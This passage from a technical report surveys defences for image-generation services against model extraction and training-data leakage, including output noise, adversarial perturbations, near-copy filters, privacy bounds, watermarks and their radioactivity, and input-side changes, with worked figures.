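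There is no formula for choosing the limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that researchers cannot yet calculate from theory how extractable a model is under a given set of constraints. A company therefore has to find its limit by trying to copy its own model.

Hu and Pang nevertheless see rationing as the only real defence against accuracy extraction. An attacker can always fit a model to whatever images the service returns, and more images improve the fit. If the service adds grain to its pictures, the copy learns to make the same grainy pictures the service sells. In their tests, extraction accuracy kept improving as the attacker collected more images, even with the other defences in place. Fidelity extraction is easier to disrupt because the attacker wants the copy to match the training set, and training on distorted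 pictures can make that match worse.

### Four ways to degrade an image

Hu and Pang tested four changes that a server can make to a finished image.

**Gaussian noise** adds an independent random number to every pixel. **Adversarial noise** is a small change calculated to fool a classifier, here into labelling every face a goldfish. **Blurring** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. At the chosen strength, the original pixel has roughly 85% of the weight, so the blur is very slight. **JPEG compression** discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

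The right-hand column gives a quality score from the published version, explained below.

| Change | Setting | Effect as the attacker collected more images | PIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.66 |
| Gaussian noise | Mean 0, variance 0.001 | Stayed stable | 23.64 |
| Adversarial noise | Target label "goldfish" | Faded | 37.91 |
| Gaussian blur | Sigma 0.4 | Faded | 47.80 |
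| JPEG compression | Quality 85 | Faded | 35.99 |

All four worsened the copy's extraction fidelity, but only Gaussian noise, of them, remained effective as the number of images grew to 90,000. One of Hu and Pang's defences that alter the latent code also remained effective. Hu and Pang show these results as curves, without a table of values.

They don't explain why the other changes faded. Slight blur and compression probably barely alter the overall distribution of images, so a copy trained on enough examples still gets close to the training set. Noise does alter the distribution, so a faithful copy will produce grainy faces however many examples the attacker collects, and the grain will worsen its FID.

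If that is right, part of the measured protection is the same loss of quality that customers see. Hu and Pang don't report the FID between the service's own noisy images and the training set, which would show whether this is so. If that FID is almost as high as the copy's, the noise has made the service's images worse without making the model harder to copy.

### The price of the noise

The usual measure of such damage is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels with the largest possible pixel value:

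PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

On a scale from 0 to 1 for pixel values, noise of variance 0.001 gives a mean squared error of 0.001, so the PSNR is 30 decibels. It is slightly higher in very dark or bright areas, where pixels can't go beyond black or white. The standard deviation is √0.001, or 0.032, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. About a third of the pixels change by more than that. The noise would show as fine grain on smooth areas such as a cheek or a clear sky.

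Hu and Pang conclude that none of their defences affects image quality, but the two measures they used, NIQE and PIQE, can't support this. Both score an image automatically, without comparing it with the original. NIQE was 18.87 for the clean images and for every defence, so it didn't detect any of the changes. On PIQE, the noisy images scored far better than the clean ones. The images were also only 64 pixels wide, so they are weak evidence of how grain would look in a large picture.

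The server can't tell who is copying the model, so it has to add the noise to every image, and honest customers get noisy images too. Hu and Pang concede that attackers could remove the noise, though they didn't test this. An attacker could use ordinary denoising software, or request the same latent code ten times and average the results. If the server draws fresh noise each time, averaging reduces the noise variance to 0.0001 and raises the PSNR to 40 decibels. The server can prevent attackers from averaging out the noise by always using the same noise for the same code.

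An attacker who knows the variance could also add equal noise to the copy's images during training, before the discriminator compares them with the collected ones. The discriminator could then no longer use the noise to tell the two sets apart, so the copy could learn the clean faces underneath. Until someone tests the defence against such countermeasures, its stable performance only shows that it works against attackers who ignore it.

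### Copying text-to-image services

There is still little research on copying diffusion models. *DiMEx* (2026) and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) instead use diffusion models to copy classifiers.

Wang and colleagues copied text-to-image models to test their RAPID defence. Their attacker sent 500 prompts to a service and fine-tuned SSD, an open diffusion model, on the resulting images. They repeated this for four kinds of picture and four service models. The attacker needs 500 images instead of 50,000 because SSD can already generate images and only needs fine-tuning to imitate the service's images of one kind of subject. A limit of 10,000 images would therefore not hinder this attack, although its aim is much narrower than copying a whole service.

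The results also show that the attack was weak. The table gives QAlign scores for pictures of animal faces, rating their quality out of 5. SSD scored 4.63 before the attack.

| Service's model | Copy without a defence | Copy of the service with RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3.02 | 1.84 |
| PixArt | 3.10 | 1.59 |
| SDXL | 3.61 | 1.64 |
| Shuttle3 | 3.56 | 1.50 |

Even without a defence, the attack made the attacker's model, SSD, worse at producing good pictures of animals. The copies may still have picked up the services' style, which QAlign doesn't measure. RAPID clearly degrades the copies further, but this test doesn't show that it would stop a competitor with far more images and computing power.

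According to Wang and colleagues, providers have reported the copying of models through their interfaces as an operational risk. The deployed countermeasure they describe protects a language model. When Anthropic's detector flags a request to Claude Fable 5 as an attempt to train a copy, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An image service could likewise send suspected copiers pictures from a weaker model. Unlike adding noise to every image, this would reduce quality only for flagged customers, though a false alarm would still give an honest customer worse images.

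Detectors look for accounts with unusual volume or timing, many near-duplicate prompts, or prompts spread across the whole range of possible pictures. An attacker can avoid detection by slowing down or mixing in ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues think only industrial-scale copying stands out, and 500 prompts is far below that scale.

### Images that look right but train badly

Random noise disturbs an image equally in all directions, most of which don't matter to a model that trains on it. A calculated perturbation can do more harm to an attacker's copy of the model for the same visible change. It usually targets the encoder, because an attacker who fine-tunes a latent diffusion model must first convert every collected image into a latent code. If an image looks normal but gets the wrong code, the copy learns from bad data.

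Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, present an output-side method called WaveGuard. A separate network receives each finished image x and produces a perturbation in one pass. Its last layer forces every value into the range from −1 to 1, and the server multiplies the result by a budget b, so no pixel can change by more than b. During training, the network learns to minimise

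‖E(x̃) − E(m)‖²

where x̃ is the protected image, E is the encoder of Stable Diffusion and m is a fixed black-and-white picture. The protected image should look like x to a person but resemble m to the encoder. A second term penalises large perturbations. To make the effect survive simple cleaning, Gao and colleagues also blur or compress the images at random during training. The network processes coarse shapes and fine detail separately, which is meant to avoid visible artefacts.

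Unlike random noise, the budget gives the company a firm limit on the damage. For example, if no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 levels, the PSNR can't fall below 30 decibels. That is about the same error as Hu and Pang's noise, so such a budget doesn't make the change invisible. To improve on noise, the change has to harm the copy more for the same loss of image quality.

Gao and colleagues report a favourable balance between protection, image quality and speed, but they tested a narrower task than copying a large commercial service. Their test service is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model by 2026, fine-tuned on four to six works by each of 28 artists, and the attacker tries to imitate its style.

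Older tools calculate a new perturbation for every image, which takes too long for an online service. Wang and colleagues timed several on images 1,024 pixels wide. PhotoGuard, Glaze and Nightshade, which people use to protect individual photographs or artworks, each took about two minutes and 33 gigabytes of graphics memory per image. At that rate, a million images would take about 33,000 hours on one graphics card. Even a method with a single optimisation step took 4.5 seconds per image.

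RAPID avoids the delay because its fine-tuned decoder adds the perturbation while producing the image. The difficulty is that one set of weights has to produce a harmful perturbation for every possible image. Telling the decoder to push each image towards a chosen target, as PhotoGuard does, works poorly, because no single change to the weights can reach all the targets at once. Wang and colleagues therefore only ask the decoder to move each image's latent code as far as possible from where it would otherwise be. With x_r for the normal image and x_p for the protected one, the loss is

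L = λᵥ · L_vis − λ_z · ‖E(x_p) − E(x_r)‖² − λ_c · ΔE(x̂_p, x_r)

L_vis measures the visible change in the image the customer gets. ΔE is the colour difference between the normal image and x̂_p, the protected image after an attacker's VAE has encoded and decoded it. Wang and colleagues added the ΔE term because a large shift in the latent code can be harmless to the attacker. When they maximised only the shift, it reached 115, but the rebuilt image had a colour difference of 2.8. Adding the colour term reduced the shift slightly, to 104, and raised the colour difference to 7.2.

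To keep the customer's image intact, L_vis combines four measures of visual quality, because images that satisfied only one still had colour shifts, blotches or noise. Wang and colleagues report that the service's images stay visually faithful.

RAPID and WaveGuard both rely on the attacker's encoder behaving like the one used to design the perturbation. An attacker might get around them with a very different encoder, or with a model that works directly on pixels. Both methods avoid the basic weakness of plain noise, which becomes more visible to customers as it does more harm to copied models. But the evidence for them so far comes from small experiments by their designers.

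### Hiding what an image reveals about its training data

Extra noise and query limits mainly protect the company. The simplest output-side measure to protect the people in the training set is to return only finished images. SecMI needs the intermediate denoising results and GSA needs the weights, so neither attack works directly on a service that withholds both. This does not reduce image quality, and few customers would miss the intermediate results.

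Black-box attacks, such as the one that varies the prompt, remain possible. An attacker may also be able to make the model reproduce a training picture. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) considers attackers who can submit any prompt and already know the captions of some training images, so they have a good idea of what to ask for.

A near-copy filter is meant to stop a service from returning memorised training images. The server compares each generated image with the training set and withholds it if the closest match is too similar. *MGE* describes early extraction attacks as generating many images and then searching them for memorised ones. The filter runs a similar search before the attacker receives the images. The newer attack in *MGE* steers generation towards training images using membership scores computed from the model, which requires more access than a service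 needs to give.

Filters can miss copies that mostly match a training picture but differ in one area, which Webster (2023) calls "template verbatims" in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. Suppose that 70% of the pixels match exactly and the rest are off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error is then 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027, or 27 times the error from Hu and Pang's noise. A filter that compares whole images might let this through. To catch it, the server has to find the matching training picture and mask out the part that varies.

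Removing duplicates from the training set doesn't fully stop a model from reproducing training images. Webster found template verbatims in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates. He extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, which is a commercial service.

A filter can also leak information. If the server refuses a request with an error message, the attacker learns that the model was about to copy a training image, which is strong evidence of membership. The server should silently generate another image instead, and ideally take the same time to respond as it does for any other request.

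The computing resources needed depend on the size of the training set. At 2,048 features per image and four bytes per feature, an index takes up about 200 megabytes for 25,000 scans and 16 terabytes for two billion web images. The index also keeps information about the private images on a live server, where someone could steal it.

The filter's effect on the images is harder to predict. Blocking true copies removes nothing a customer should have. But ordinary chest scans look much alike, so a strict threshold would also block new images that merely resemble a training image. Images of rare tumours may be affected most, because a model that learned a tumour from a single patient may only be able to copy that patient's scan. A hospital should therefore record the share of images the filter blocks in each diagnostic group, as well as the FID of those that remain.

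### What a small release guarantees

A hospital that publishes 1,000 synthetic scans reveals less than one that publishes a million, or the model itself. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, work out how much protection this gives when the developer trains a GAN without any added noise. They prove that n images from a GAN trained on m examples satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any ε above zero, as long as

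δ > nΓ / (ε(1 − e^−ε)) · (2Δ/m + τ) + 2ξ

Here Δ is the largest score a discriminator can give, and Γ measures how complex it is to describe the difference between two generators using discriminators. The term τ covers the GAN's learning errors, and ξ is a small probability that the analysis fails. If τ and ξ are negligible, δ is on the order of n/m.

Replacing one of m training examples changes the discriminator's average score by at most 2Δ/m. A well-trained GAN matches these averages, so generators trained on the original and altered datasets must have nearly the same distribution. A single generated image therefore reveals very little about the replaced example, and n images reveal up to n times as much.

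The proof requires three things of the networks:

- A weighted sum of discriminators can express the log of the ratio between any two generators' densities. This holds for some invertible generators with suitably deep discriminators.
- The discriminators' scores are bounded, and for every discriminator in the set, its negative is also in the set.
- A small change to a discriminator's weights, which are bounded too, causes only a small change in its scores.

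The theorem also requires the training examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and several scans of the same patient aren't independent. It covers GANs but doesn't apply to diffusion models, whose training doesn't use a discriminator.

If a hospital trains on 100,000 scans and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones, n/m is 0.01. At ε = 1, and with the unknown constants set to 1, δ is about 0.016. But δ should be well below 1/m, which is 0.00001 here, and it is about 1,600 times that value. If the hospital instead published 1,000 of the real scans, chosen at random, the release would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. The theorem's guarantee is therefore no stronger than that of a procedure that completely exposes 1,000 patients.

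The synthetic scans may still reveal less than real ones, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the leak. Lin and colleagues show that this limit is tight only for a single image and a very small ε. The true leak from 1,000 images may be much smaller, but the theorem can't prove it. Raising ε doesn't give a useful guarantee either, because with the same constants, reducing δ to a tenth of 1/m would take an ε of about 10,000.

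The error term τ is a further problem, because it doesn't shrink as m grows and the formula multiplies it by n. Part of τ is proportional to the number of weights in the discriminator and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples drawn during training. For a discriminator with a million weights, whose scores change no faster than its weights do, getting that part below 0.00001 would take more than 10²⁵ draws, far more than any real training run makes. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of why larger training sets and smaller releases help than as a guarantee that a hospital could cite. Lin and colleagues say that a meaningful guarantee needs something like DP-SGD.

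They also prove a more encouraging limit on membership inference. Even if the attacker can draw unlimited images from the GAN, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates is at most of the order of m^(−1/4), where m is the size of the training set. Making the training set 16 times larger halves this limit. The limit doesn't depend on the number of published images, so the hospital gains more from adding patients than from rationing scans. But it applies to the attack's average success across the training set, and a patient with an unusual scan could be much easier to identify than the average patient.

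## Marking images so that a copied model can be recognised

A company that can't stop a customer from copying its model may still be able to prove the copying by watermarking the model's images. A watermark is an invisible pattern that the company's detector can find. It doesn't make extraction harder, because an attacker can train on marked images as easily as on clean ones.

The company may want to answer three different questions:

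- Is this image from my model?
- Is this model a stolen file of mine?
- Was this model trained on my model's images?

Tracing an image to its source, recognising a stolen model file and recognising a new model trained on the original's images are different tasks, and a mark that works for one may be useless for the others. If the server adds the mark to each finished image, a thief who takes only the model file gets a model that produces unmarked images. In the open release of Stable Diffusion, users could remove the watermark by disabling a single line of code. A mark trained into the weights stays with the stolen file, but it doesn't necessarily pass to a new model trained on the images. Most published detection rates measure only how well a mark traces an image to its source.

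### A mark in the decoder

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, hide a 48-bit message in every image that a latent diffusion model makes. They change only the VAE decoder:

1. Train two networks together, one that hides messages in photographs and an extractor that reads them. Crop, compress or otherwise alter the images in between, so that the extractor learns to cope with edits.
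2. Discard the hiding network. Adjust the extractor so that on unmarked images each bit is 0 or 1 equally often and doesn't depend on the other bits.
3. Choose a random signature of 48 bits.
4. Fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads this signature from its images.

The loss in the last step is L = Lₘ + λLᵢ, where Lₘ penalises wrong bits and Lᵢ penalises visible differences from the original decoder's image. Fine-tuning takes a minute on one graphics card and does not slow generation.

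To test an image, the company counts how many extracted bits match the signature. Each bit of an unmarked image matches with probability ½, so the chance of at least τ matches is

FPR = Σⱼ₌τ⁴⁸ C(48, j) / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of 48. Requiring 44 matches gives a false-positive rate just below one in a billion. At one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. A rate that low is too small to measure directly. It comes from the formula, which is valid only if step 2 has made the bits independent.

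The mark lowered the FID by 0.3, to 19.6, so it did no measurable harm. The PSNR between marked and unmarked versions of an image was 30 decibels, which corresponds to the same average error as the Gaussian noise that Hu and Pang added. But the decoder learned to put its changes in textured areas rather than in plain backgrounds, where grain would show.

A company can give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature. Among 100,000 signatures, the test identified the right one for 98% of unedited images. Two customers can interfere with identification by averaging the weights of their copies, which randomises the bits where their signatures differ. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a successor that mixes the user's message into the latent code, so the company doesn't have to fine-tune a decoder for every user.

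Stable Signature can also help identify a stolen model file. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the mark by further fine-tuning, the images developed visible flaws before the mark weakened much. However, if the company built its model on a public VAE, a thief could replace the marked decoder with the public one. Another successor in the same survey marks the denoising network instead, with a mark that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word.

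### A mark in the starting noise

Tree-Ring, from Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, needs no training. The server marks the noise from which a diffusion model starts, which makes this an input-side defence:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and calculate its Fourier transform, which expresses it as a sum of waves.
2. Replace the values in a circle around the lowest frequencies with a secret key, a set of concentric rings with one constant value each.
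3. Transform the result back and generate the image as usual.
4. To test an image, run the denoising steps in reverse to estimate its starting noise. The tester uses an empty prompt, since the original one is usually unknown.
5. Transform the estimate and compare it with the key.

The score for the comparison is

s = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

where k is the key, y is the transformed estimate inside the circle and σ² is the average of |yᵢ|². For an unmarked image, y is close to Gaussian, so s follows a known distribution and the tester can calculate how often chance would produce a score that small. Rings also keep their shape when someone rotates the picture.

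At a 1% false-positive rate, Wen and colleagues detected the mark in practically all unedited images from Stable Diffusion 2, and in 69% on average when they included edited ones. Marking the images raised the FID from 25.29 to 25.93. A key made entirely of zeros, which looks less like Gaussian noise, raised it to 26.56.

Tree-Ring shifts every image in a similar way. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) describes an attack that estimates this shift by comparing the average marked image with the average unmarked one. An attacker can then add the mark to a picture the company never made, which undermines the mark's value as evidence. Tree-Ring also has few keys that a tester can reliably tell apart, so it is poorly suited to tracing individual customers.

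Gaussian Shading stores a message in the signs of the noise values. As *Dual-Guard* (2026) describes, the server repeats the message to fill the latent code, scrambles the result with a secret mask, then draws a positive number for each scrambled 1 and a negative number for each 0. Over many random masks, each value has the same Gaussian distribution as ordinary noise, so the mark should hardly affect quality.

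But if the server keeps using one mask and one message, every position always has the same sign. *OSI* (2026) describes this as giving each watermark a fixed subset of the latent space. Each image may look normal while the collection becomes less varied, so a company should check recall as well as FID. The company could change the mask for every image, but it would then have to find the right mask when testing.

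In *Gaussian Shannon*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) add an error-correcting code to the message so that the tester can recover all 256 bits exactly even if some signs come out wrong. They compare several marks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a false-positive rate of one in a million, with edits that include heavy compression, blurring and brightening. PRC, another mark in the starting noise, uses a pseudorandom code.

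| Mark | FID | Detected, unedited | Detected, average over edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.26 | | |
| Stable Signature | 25.07 | 100% | 67.5% |
| Tree-Ring | 25.13 | 100% | 89.9% |
| PRC | 24.68 | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian Shading | 24.48 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian Shannon | 24.42 | 100% | 100% |

None of the marks raises FID by as much as one point. The differences of about 0.2 at the bottom of the table are probably too small to be meaningful, since on Stable Diffusion 2.0 Gaussian Shading had a slightly lower FID than the unmarked model. Watermarks reduce image quality very little compared with the other defences in this report.

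Running a diffusion model in reverse for every test is slow. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, avoid it by mixing a fixed noise pattern A into the starting noise z,

z′ = √(1 − α) · z + √α · A

and training a small detector to recognise the effect in the finished image. A larger α makes the mark easier to detect but the images less varied. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, at a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 99.8% of images on average over unedited images and eight kinds of edit, against 90.9% for Stable Signature. They set the threshold separately for each kind of edit, which a company can't do when it doesn't know how someone edited an image. Gaussian noise reduced Stable Signature's detection rate to 49%, so a server that also adds noise to its images could weaken its own mark.

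### Does the mark survive training?

To show that someone trained a model on its images, a company needs a mark that reappears in the new model's output. Researchers call such a mark radioactive. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested whether watermarks are radioactive by generating marked images with one model, training a second model on them and running the detector on the second model's images. In the tests on latent diffusion models, both models were Stable Diffusion 2.1. They fine-tuned all of the second model's weights for ten epochs because training from scratch would have cost too much.

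The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than guessing. The Recipe method marks the first model's training images. The pixel diffusion models work directly on pictures 32 pixels wide.

| Mark | First model → second model | First model's images | Second model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel diffusion → pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% |
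| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion → pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion → latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Stable Signature | Latent diffusion → latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| PRC | Latent diffusion → latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| WIAR | Autoregressive → same type | 90–97% | 29–38% |

The marks did not transfer at all from one latent diffusion model to another, even when the second model was fine-tuned on a single marked image for 800 epochs. The VAE removes Recipe's mark, which consists of fine detail, but the other three marks survive encoding and decoding. Meintz and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of those three to adding and removing noise in latent space during training.

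The same paper introduces WIAR, a mark for autoregressive models, which build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. At each step, the server secretly divides the possible tokens into a green and a red list and makes the green ones more likely. A tester then checks for the mark by counting green tokens. WIAR raised the FID by 0.7 to 1.1 from starting values of 4.5 to 6.5, a larger relative increase than the marks for diffusion models caused. It also failed to transfer to Stable Diffusion, or between two types of autoregressive model that divide images into tokens differently.

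Later results show that latent diffusion doesn't erase every mark. *BitMark* (2025) reports that after Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on marked images from Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model, the mark was detected in 96.9% of the fine-tuned model's images at a 1% false-positive rate. Kociszewski and colleagues report that SERUM's mark also remains detectable after fine-tuning. *HMARK* (2025) aims for the same result by slightly changing an image's content instead of its pixels.

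The designers of these marks ran the tests themselves, so a company should repeat them on the models its attackers are likely to use. It should also check image quality after each round of training. Meintz and colleagues tested DIAGNOSIS, which marks training images by warping them slightly. Its detector flagged all of the first model's images and 75% of the second's, but the second model's images were much worse.

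### Recognising a stolen GAN without a mark

Hailong Hu, who developed the GAN extraction attacks with Pang, takes a different approach to ownership. Hu (2023), in *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, leaves the company's GAN unchanged and trains a classifier to recognise its copies:

1. Train the target GAN on one set of images.
2. Copy it by extraction, to get an example of a stolen model.
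3. Train an independent GAN on different images from the same distribution, as an example of an honest model.
4. Train a classifier to tell the stolen model's images from the honest model's.
5. Run the classifier on images from the suspect model.

The company needs only the suspect model's images for this, and its own images don't change, so FID is unaffected. Hu reports that the method recognises both stolen files and models made by extraction. The extraction results described earlier suggest why it can work. The best copy of Progressive GAN matched the target's images much more closely than it matched the training set, so it had learned the target's peculiarities as well as how to generate faces.

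The method requires a second set of suitable images and at least two extra training runs. It also depends on how well the example honest model represents real competitors' models. A competitor who independently trained the same GAN design on similar pictures might produce similar flaws, and the classifier must not label that as copying.

For latent diffusion models, LatentTracer also works without an embedded mark. *GaussMarker* (2025) describes the method as treating the traces a model naturally leaves in its images as a watermark, and testing how well the model can reconstruct a given image. The method addresses where an image came from, but not whether someone trained another model on that image.

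### How many flagged images are enough?

Suppose a company generates 100 images with a suspect model, and its detector has a 1% false-positive rate per image. An innocent model would have one flagged image on average. If the false positives are independent, the chance of at least k flagged images is

P(X ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖ¹⁰⁰ C(100, j) · 0.01ʲ · 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

| Flagged images | Chance of at least this many from an innocent model |
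|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 13 |
| 5 | 1 in 290 |
| 7 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 120,000 |

Five flagged images would justify a closer look, and eight would be convincing evidence of copying if the assumptions hold. A company that screens 1,000 models that aren't copies should expect about three to reach five flags and probably none to reach eight.

A common shortcut is to measure how many standard deviations the count is above its expected value. Meintz and colleagues use a threshold of four, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00003 under a normal distribution. With 100 images, five flags pass this threshold, but the exact probability is 0.0034, about 100 times higher, because the normal approximation is poor when the expected count is only one.

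The detector's results may not be independent if the images are too similar. Suppose the company uses ten prompts and gets ten nearly identical images from each, so that the detector flags either all ten images from a prompt or none of them. The chance of at least ten flagged images from a model that was not copied is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The company should use 100 varied prompts, choose them in advance and count every image.

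The 1% false-positive rate must also hold for images in the suspect model's style. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, a model that was not copied has a 13% chance of reaching eight flags. The company can check the rate by running the detector on unmarked images in a similar style from other models.

A low count of flagged images doesn't rule out copying. A model that wasn't trained on watermarked images would produce one flag in 100 on average, but Meintz and colleagues' detection rates imply the same result for a latent diffusion model trained on images marked with Stable Signature.

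If a GAN that was not copied happens to resemble the company's, Hu's classifier may flag most of its images, and testing a thousand of them would give no better evidence of copying than testing a hundred. The relevant false-positive rate is the share of uncopied models that the classifier wrongly identifies as copies, and measuring it requires many independently trained models.

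## Changing latent codes and prompts before generation

A watermark helps a company only after someone has copied its model, but the server can also make copying harder by changing the latent codes that customers send, so that the images they collect are a poor sample of what the model can make. In text-to-image models, the server can change the prompt to stop the model from reproducing training pictures. Both approaches change the input rather than the finished image, so each picture can look as good as before, but the customer loses variety, control, or some of the match between picture and prompt.

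### Points on a line between two codes

Hu and Pang tested two defences of this kind on Progressive GAN faces. In linear interpolation, the customer sends a batch of latent codes. The server picks two of them at random, a and b, and makes images from nine points on the line between them:

z = (1 − t) · a + t · b, with t between 0 and 1

It repeats this with new pairs until it has as many images as the customer requested. An attacker who asks for 50,000 unrelated faces gets about 5,600 sequences of nine images, and in each sequence one face gradually turns into another.

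Hu and Pang give two reasons why this hinders copying: the images are more alike, so the attacker learns less from each one, and the points on the line don't follow the distribution that the model was trained on.

The mismatch appears in a latent code with two coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The midpoint of two independent codes a and b is (a + b)/2, and each of its coordinates has variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½. At a fraction t of the way from a to b, the variance is (1 − t)² + t², which is below 1 everywhere between the endpoints. About 13.5% of ordinary codes lie more than 2 units from the centre, but only 1.8% of midpoints do. If the outlying codes produce the more unusual faces, the attacker rarely gets them.

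With Progressive GAN's 512 coordinates, the mismatch is much larger. Nearly all ordinary codes have a length close to √512, or 22.6, while midpoints have a length of about 16. The generator almost never received such short codes in training.

However, the standard version of Progressive GAN first rescales every code to the same length. A point on the line has a random direction, like any other code, so rescaling turns it into an ordinary one. Images within each run are still alike, but a larger collection makes up for this, since 90,000 images come from 10,000 different pairs. This would explain why Hu and Pang found that linear interpolation protected the model less as the attacker collected more images.

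### Moving a code towards an attribute

In semantic interpolation, the server moves each code in a direction that changes something a person would notice, such as age or hair. To find the direction for glasses, for example, the developer takes these steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled photographs to score how clearly a face has glasses.
2. Generate images from random latent codes, and record each code with its image's score.
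3. Label the k codes with the highest scores positive and the k codes with the lowest scores negative.
4. Train a linear support vector machine on these codes. This is a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from both.
5. Take the direction n at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length 1. Moving a code along n should add glasses to the face and change little else.

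The server then makes the image from z + 3n instead of z. Hu and Pang used a step size of 3 for all attributes. They chose twelve of the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, including youth, baldness, wavy hair, hats and smiling. Each code yields twelve images, one per attribute, so 50,000 images come from about 4,200 codes.

This defence stayed effective as the attacker's collection grew to 90,000 images. A likely reason is that the step shifts every code the same way. Along the direction n, ordinary codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in 740 lies beyond 3. After the step, half do, and rescaling the code's length hardly changes this. Collecting more images only gives the attacker a larger sample of the same shifted distribution, so a copy trained on it will produce far too many hats and bald heads. Similarity between images can't fully explain the result, because linear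 interpolation makes the images even more alike, as Hu and Pang note.

### Good single images, less variety

Hu and Pang report that neither defence reduces image quality. On PIQE, where lower is better, the images scored 42.66 with no defence, 42.62 with linear interpolation and 40.04 with semantic interpolation. The claim is plausible for single images because the generator still makes every picture in the usual way, although PIQE was a poor measure of the damage from added noise.

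But PIQE scores each image separately, so it doesn't measure whether twelve images show the same person. A game studio that ordered 1,000 background faces would get about 83 people in twelve versions each, which would be much less useful than 1,000 different people even if every face looked fine. Hu and Pang report no measure of variety for either defence.

FID would measure part of this loss. It should rise if too many faces have hats, because the average features change. It can miss repetition because it compares only means and covariances, which can be right even in a large set made of near-identical groups. Recall is more sensitive to repetition because the sphere around each generated image reaches only as far as one of its nearest generated neighbours. Close variants shrink the spheres, so fewer real images fall inside them. A company should therefore calculate recall on a batch of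 the size that customers buy and compare it with recall on the same number of undefended images.

Customers also lose control over which face they get. Someone who sends a latent code may want to get the same face again or change it in small steps, but linear interpolation mixes that code with a random one, so the same code can return a different face each time. This hardly matters to a customer who wants a single random portrait.

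An attacker who knows the defence could get around it. If a request contains two copies of the same code, every point between them is that code, so the server returns the unaltered image, though the attacker needs twice the usual number of queries. Against semantic interpolation, the attacker could find n with the five steps above and send z − 3n. One of the twelve returned images would then be the one for z. Hu and Pang tested neither attack. The server can block both by drawing all the codes itself, but then honest customers can't choose codes either.

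### Prompts that retrieve training pictures

A prompt can make a text-to-image model reproduce a particular training picture. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, ran 100,000 real users' prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the results with about 40% of its training set. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network trained to detect copies, on which a score above 0.5 usually indicates at least a partial copy. About 1.2% of the images scored above 0.5 against a training picture. The true rate could be higher because the search covered less than half the training set, although some of the matches were only pictures with similar plain textures.

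Duplicate training pictures are one cause of copying, but captions also affect it. In fine-tuning experiments, Somepalli and colleagues found much less copying when the duplicates of a picture had different captions. They compare a very specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. Slightly changing such a caption when it is used as a prompt should therefore stop the model from retrieving the picture.

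The simplest defences change latent codes or prompts at random. The results in the table come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures, some of them duplicated along with their captions. The similarity column gives the score that the most similar 5% of generated images exceed.

| Change | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 16.94 | 30.62 |
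| Add noise to the prompt's embedding | 0.639 | 17.36 | 30.42 |
| Repeat words from the prompt | 0.602 | 16.84 | 30.13 |
| Insert random numbers | 0.568 | 17.35 | 29.74 |
| Insert or substitute random words | 0.555 | 17.75 | 29.69 |
| For comparison: vary the captions in training | 0.470 | 16.22 | 30.03 |

(An embedding is the list of vectors into which the text encoder turns the prompt.)

Random words reduced copying most among the input-side changes, but 5% of the images still scored above 0.555. They also lowered the CLIP score most, as expected from adding words like "dachsh" and "compositions" to a prompt like "Classic Cars for Sale". The FID rose by 0.8, but this FID measures distance from the training pictures, so some of the rise may come from less copying rather than worse images. Varying the captions in training did better than random words on all three measures, but a company can't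 use it on a model that is already trained.

Banning words from prompts is cruder and easier to get around. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they produced images resembling a famous copyrighted photograph, but other prompts could still produce similar images.

### Detecting a memorised prompt and adjusting it

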